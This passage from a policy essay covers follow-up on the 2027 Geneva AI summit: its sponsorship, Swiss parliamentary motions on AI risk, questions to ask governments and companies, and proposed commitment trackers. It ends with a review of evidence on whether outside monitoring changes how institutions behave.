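UVEK and EDA also offered sponsors access to the most influential decision-makers in the field, depending on the level of partnership. A seat on a panel does not necessarily break the government's later promise about sponsors' influence, but a rights group without 250,000 francs has to be invited to get one. The obvious question is whether the offer still stands and, if so, which sponsors have accepted it. One official partner is already known, because digitalswitzerland's *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027* announces that this Swiss digital initiative will hold a large side event, though it leaves open what, if anything, digitalswitzerland paid.

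The ministries looked for sponsors because the government had decided that the summit should need no additional federal money, which left a gap of about 2 million francs. By the end of 2025, cantons, companies, foundations, universities and civil society institutions had promised 2.5 million, 1.75 million of it in writing. Spreading the funding this way probably gives any one sponsor less leverage than a single large donor would have.

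### Pressure from the Swiss parliament

Swiss legislators have already changed what people can ask about the 2027 AI summit in Geneva. In early October 2026, members of all six parliamentary groups in the National Council, the larger chamber, demanded that the government put global AI risks at the centre of the summit and work towards verifiable results, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*. Rösti had wanted to present Switzerland as a place for research and innovation and to keep regulation minimal.

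Their motions would instruct the government to work at the summit towards internationally coordinated minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models. They would also require it to support a network for shared safety standards and independent evaluation. cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an* reported that the government is willing to accept the motions but gave no reasons. The National Council votes next, and a motion binds the government only if both chambers adopt it.

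The government rejected a stronger motion from Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 others. They wanted the government to use the summit to start a process towards a binding treaty on severe risks, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

Gerhard Andrey, a Green who sponsored the accepted motions, believes they had an effect. In the Inside IT column *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*, Andrey writes that the government was hesitant at first but has since become keener on the idea and speaks more ambitiously about the summit. A sponsor has an interest in this account, though the order of events fits it. The motions still say only "work towards", so the useful question is when Switzerland sent other governments a text on minimum standards, and to which ones.

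### Questions for December 2026

Six months before the summit, the programme can still change. Switzerland planned to start working groups on it in September 2026 and to hold preparatory events from the last quarter of the year.

For companies, through the press office:

- In which publication will you release the statistics on AI use that you promised in New Delhi, and on what date?
- Which passage of your current safety framework carries out your Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks you cannot keep below your thresholds?

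For governments, through a parliamentary question:

- Which minister will attend, and on which earlier summit promises will that minister report?
- Have you received a draft of the Geneva declaration, and when?

For the Swiss hosts, through a freedom of information request:

- Who belongs to each working group, and who chose them?
- Which sponsors have signed a contract, for how much and in return for what?
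- How much of the budget will pay for civil society participants to travel to Geneva?

Switzerland is mainly inviting ministers responsible for AI instead of heads of government, partly because hosting presidents and prime ministers would cost several million francs more. This should help legislators at home, because the minister who goes to Geneva is likely to be the one who has to answer their questions. This is also the time to submit consultation responses, each with one request specific enough to compare with the final text.

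### Questions for 21 and 22 June 2027

Information requests are too slow to help during a summit, so journalists in the building have the best chance of getting an answer. Others can give these journalists questions in advance.

- To a company: What will you do because of today's promise that you were not already doing last month?
- To a government that signs: Which sentence commits you to a definite act, and by when?
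- To a government that does not sign: Which sentence would have had to change?
- To the hosts: Where is the official list of signatories, and which passages of the declaration came from a working group or consultation?

Asking a government that refuses to sign which sentence it objects to would have been useful in Paris, where Britain complained of a lack of "practical clarity" but did not identify a sentence. Asking companies what a promise would change is awkward for them, because many summit promises describe existing practice. There is nothing wrong with promising to continue something useful, but readers should know that the company already does it.

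The New Delhi deadline for statistics on AI use also falls on 21 June. Before publishing a list of companies that missed it, a checker should give each one a day or two to point to a report.

### Questions for December 2027 and June 2028

By December 2027 the negotiations will be over, and the strictest barrier to access to documents under Swiss law will probably no longer apply, though other exemptions may, such as the one protecting foreign relations. That will be the time to ask the Swiss government for successive drafts of the declaration, the final accounts and the list of organisations that attended. Other governments may also have copies of the drafts.

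Companies and governments will have had only six months to act, so questions should be about preparation. Who is responsible for the promise? How many staff or how much money have you assigned to it? When will you publish the first result? A shareholder could ask Microsoft's board the first question at its December meeting. In parliaments, it is better to ask for the date of the last official meeting on a promise than for an "update", which a minister can fill with other achievements.

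In June 2028 the questions should be about results. For each promise, the checker asks for the document, test or payment that fulfilled it, and records the promise as done, partly done, not done or unknown. If a company or government reports a delay, the checker asks what new date it has set.

By then, the United Arab Emirates will be hosting or about to host. It has no freedom of information law comparable to Switzerland's, so outsiders will depend more on documents that other governments hold. They can ask both hosts whether Switzerland handed over a list of unfinished promises, and on what date. If neither has such a list, the "stable and effective processes" that Rösti wanted do not yet cover follow-up.

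### Partnership on AI's trackers

Few organisations can keep up this work for years, so several have proposed ways to make it routine. A week after the New Delhi summit, Partnership on AI promised to track progress on past and future summit commitments. Its *Building Momentum* says that people must be able to state clearly what participants agreed at each summit and how far they have carried it out. Partnership on AI also planned regular calls to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts.

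In July 2026, Partnership on AI announced two projects that might help with this, according to its *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026). The Global AI Progress Hub is meant to be a public tracker where organisations report their actions and results. An annual report, *Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress*, is meant to assess independently whether these actions have real effects.

Neither project is quite what the coalition promised in February. A commitment tracker has to start from the summit texts and include every signatory, whether or not it submits anything. In the hub, organisations choose what to share, so they could report their successes and leave out broken promises. The annual assessment could correct for this omission, but only if its assessors look for missing entries. The announcements also give no launch date for either project, so Partnership on AI's promise has the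 same weakness as many summit promises.

Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta and Microsoft helped to found the coalition, and all five signed the Seoul commitments. These ties give the coalition access that a campaign group would not have, and perhaps make companies more willing to share evidence. But it would be assessing its own partners. It could reassure readers by publishing its scoring rules in advance, naming who pays for the assessment and letting people with no connection to the partners decide the scores.

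### A register, a secretariat and two tracks

The Global Network Initiative and its Delhi partner gathered proposals at the May 2026 workshop from more than 65 people across five regions. Participants wanted a public register of commitments, each with a named owner and a timeline, along with reviews between summits and some independent monitoring. The Asian group suggested that anyone who proposes a summit session should have to name an owner and a review process for any commitments made there.

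Participants discussed several existing models. In the UN's Universal Periodic Review, governments examine one another's human rights records, and some groups track the resulting recommendations with traffic-light colours. Under the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, countries disclose what oil, gas and mining companies pay to governments. The North American group liked the idea of annual reviews with named members, but thought a simple tracker might be more achievable.

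The Oxford-led group went further in July 2026, when Velasco and colleagues renewed their January 2025 case for a more durable secretariat and two tracks of participation. They also called for hosts to coordinate their agendas and for technical meetings to complement the summits. The two tracks are meant to let public participation grow without displacing sustained work on frontier AI. This addresses a real difficulty, because risk thresholds are hard to negotiate at a meeting for thousands of people.

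Two tracks could also make civil society's exclusion permanent. If the smaller track contained only governments and companies, civil society would have a large public event but no access to the decisions, much as it did in New Delhi. The design would be easier to defend if the smaller track included some independent researchers and rights groups and published its agendas and results.

There are good arguments against a heavier structure. Hosts put their leaders' prestige behind a summit partly because they can shape it, as the Oxford group itself acknowledged in 2025. A secretariat needs money, and its largest funders might gain more influence than a rotating host has now. The United States, one of the most important members of the series, has objected strongly to international "bureaucracies" and might leave if a formal body were created. The Latin American group at the May workshop added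 that the growing number of overlapping AI forums is a problem.

These arguments are much weaker against a register. In a 2025 paper, Swiss officials at UVEK and EDA describe an informal "troika" of the previous, current and next hosts. The troika could keep a public list of promises with a small staff and no treaty, and each host could still choose its own theme. The participants in the May workshop were not asking for a new bureaucracy either. Common risk thresholds are a harder case because they need technical work between summits, and the lapse of the Seoul plan suggests that 27 governments will not do that work unless someone is assigned to it.

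### Does monitoring change conduct?

All this work assumes that governments and companies behave differently when someone is checking. The evidence from G7 summits cannot settle whether they do. In *Economic Summit Declarations, 1975–1989* (1992), the economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels found that the summit countries had fulfilled only about a third of what they promised on the economy. The latest average from the G7 Research Group, which began scoring only after that period, is 80%.

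This difference cannot be attributed to the scoring, because the two studies cover different promises and use different scales. Scores also often rise between the group's interim and final reports, as they did for the 2025 promise on small firms, but by then governments have had more time to act, and they would probably have taken some of these steps without being scored. Studies of the G20 that score every member have the same problem, because they have no unmonitored members for comparison.

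Studies of companies have better comparisons. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel studied several hundred American companies when a rating agency extended its environmental ratings to firms it had not covered before. Companies that received poor ratings later improved their environmental performance more than companies with better ratings or no rating. The comparison with unrated firms matters because firms with unusually bad results often improve without outside pressure. The ratings plausibly had an effect, though the agency did not choose the firms at random.

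Water suppliers in Massachusetts provide a cleaner test. From the late 1990s, a federal rule required larger suppliers to mail customers a yearly report on water quality, including any violations. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead compared 517 suppliers between 1990 and 2003 and estimated that the mailing requirement reduced violations by 30–44%.

Such a finding can easily be wrong, as research on restaurant hygiene grades shows. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display letter grades in 1998, and in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated that this cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. The study became a standard argument for public ratings. In 2019, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined it with more data and found no reliable effect.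 A large salmonella outbreak had raised the number of cases in southern California before the grades began, so some of the later fall was a return to normal.

The strongest design is an experiment. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that were required to have pollution audits. Ordinarily, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For a randomly selected group, the researchers assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and had some readings rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

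The Gujarat result is a reason to favor independent audits of AI companies over audits in which the company picks and pays the auditor. But the state regulator in Gujarat could fine or close a plant, and water customers in Massachusetts could complain to a supplier they depended on. A summit tracker has no such power unless a legislator, regulator, customer or investor uses its findings. Monitoring is therefore more likely to change conduct where a law also covers the promise, as California's now does for safety frameworks.

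Those who are scored may also put pressure on the scorer. In 2021 the World Bank ended *Doing Business*, its influential ranking of countries' business rules, after an investigation found that staff had altered data in the 2018 edition to improve China's rank, which stayed at 78th instead of falling to 85th. A host government, or a coalition with company members, would face similar temptations if it ran a tracker, which is a good reason to publish the evidence behind every score.

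A researcher could cheaply test whether asking governments about their summit promises affects what they do. About 90 countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The researcher could randomly choose half of them, ask each what it had done about a particular passage, and ask again three months later. Scorers who did not know which governments had been asked could then compare the two halves using only public documents. Any difference would be much better evidence of the effect of follow-up than another rise in an average score.
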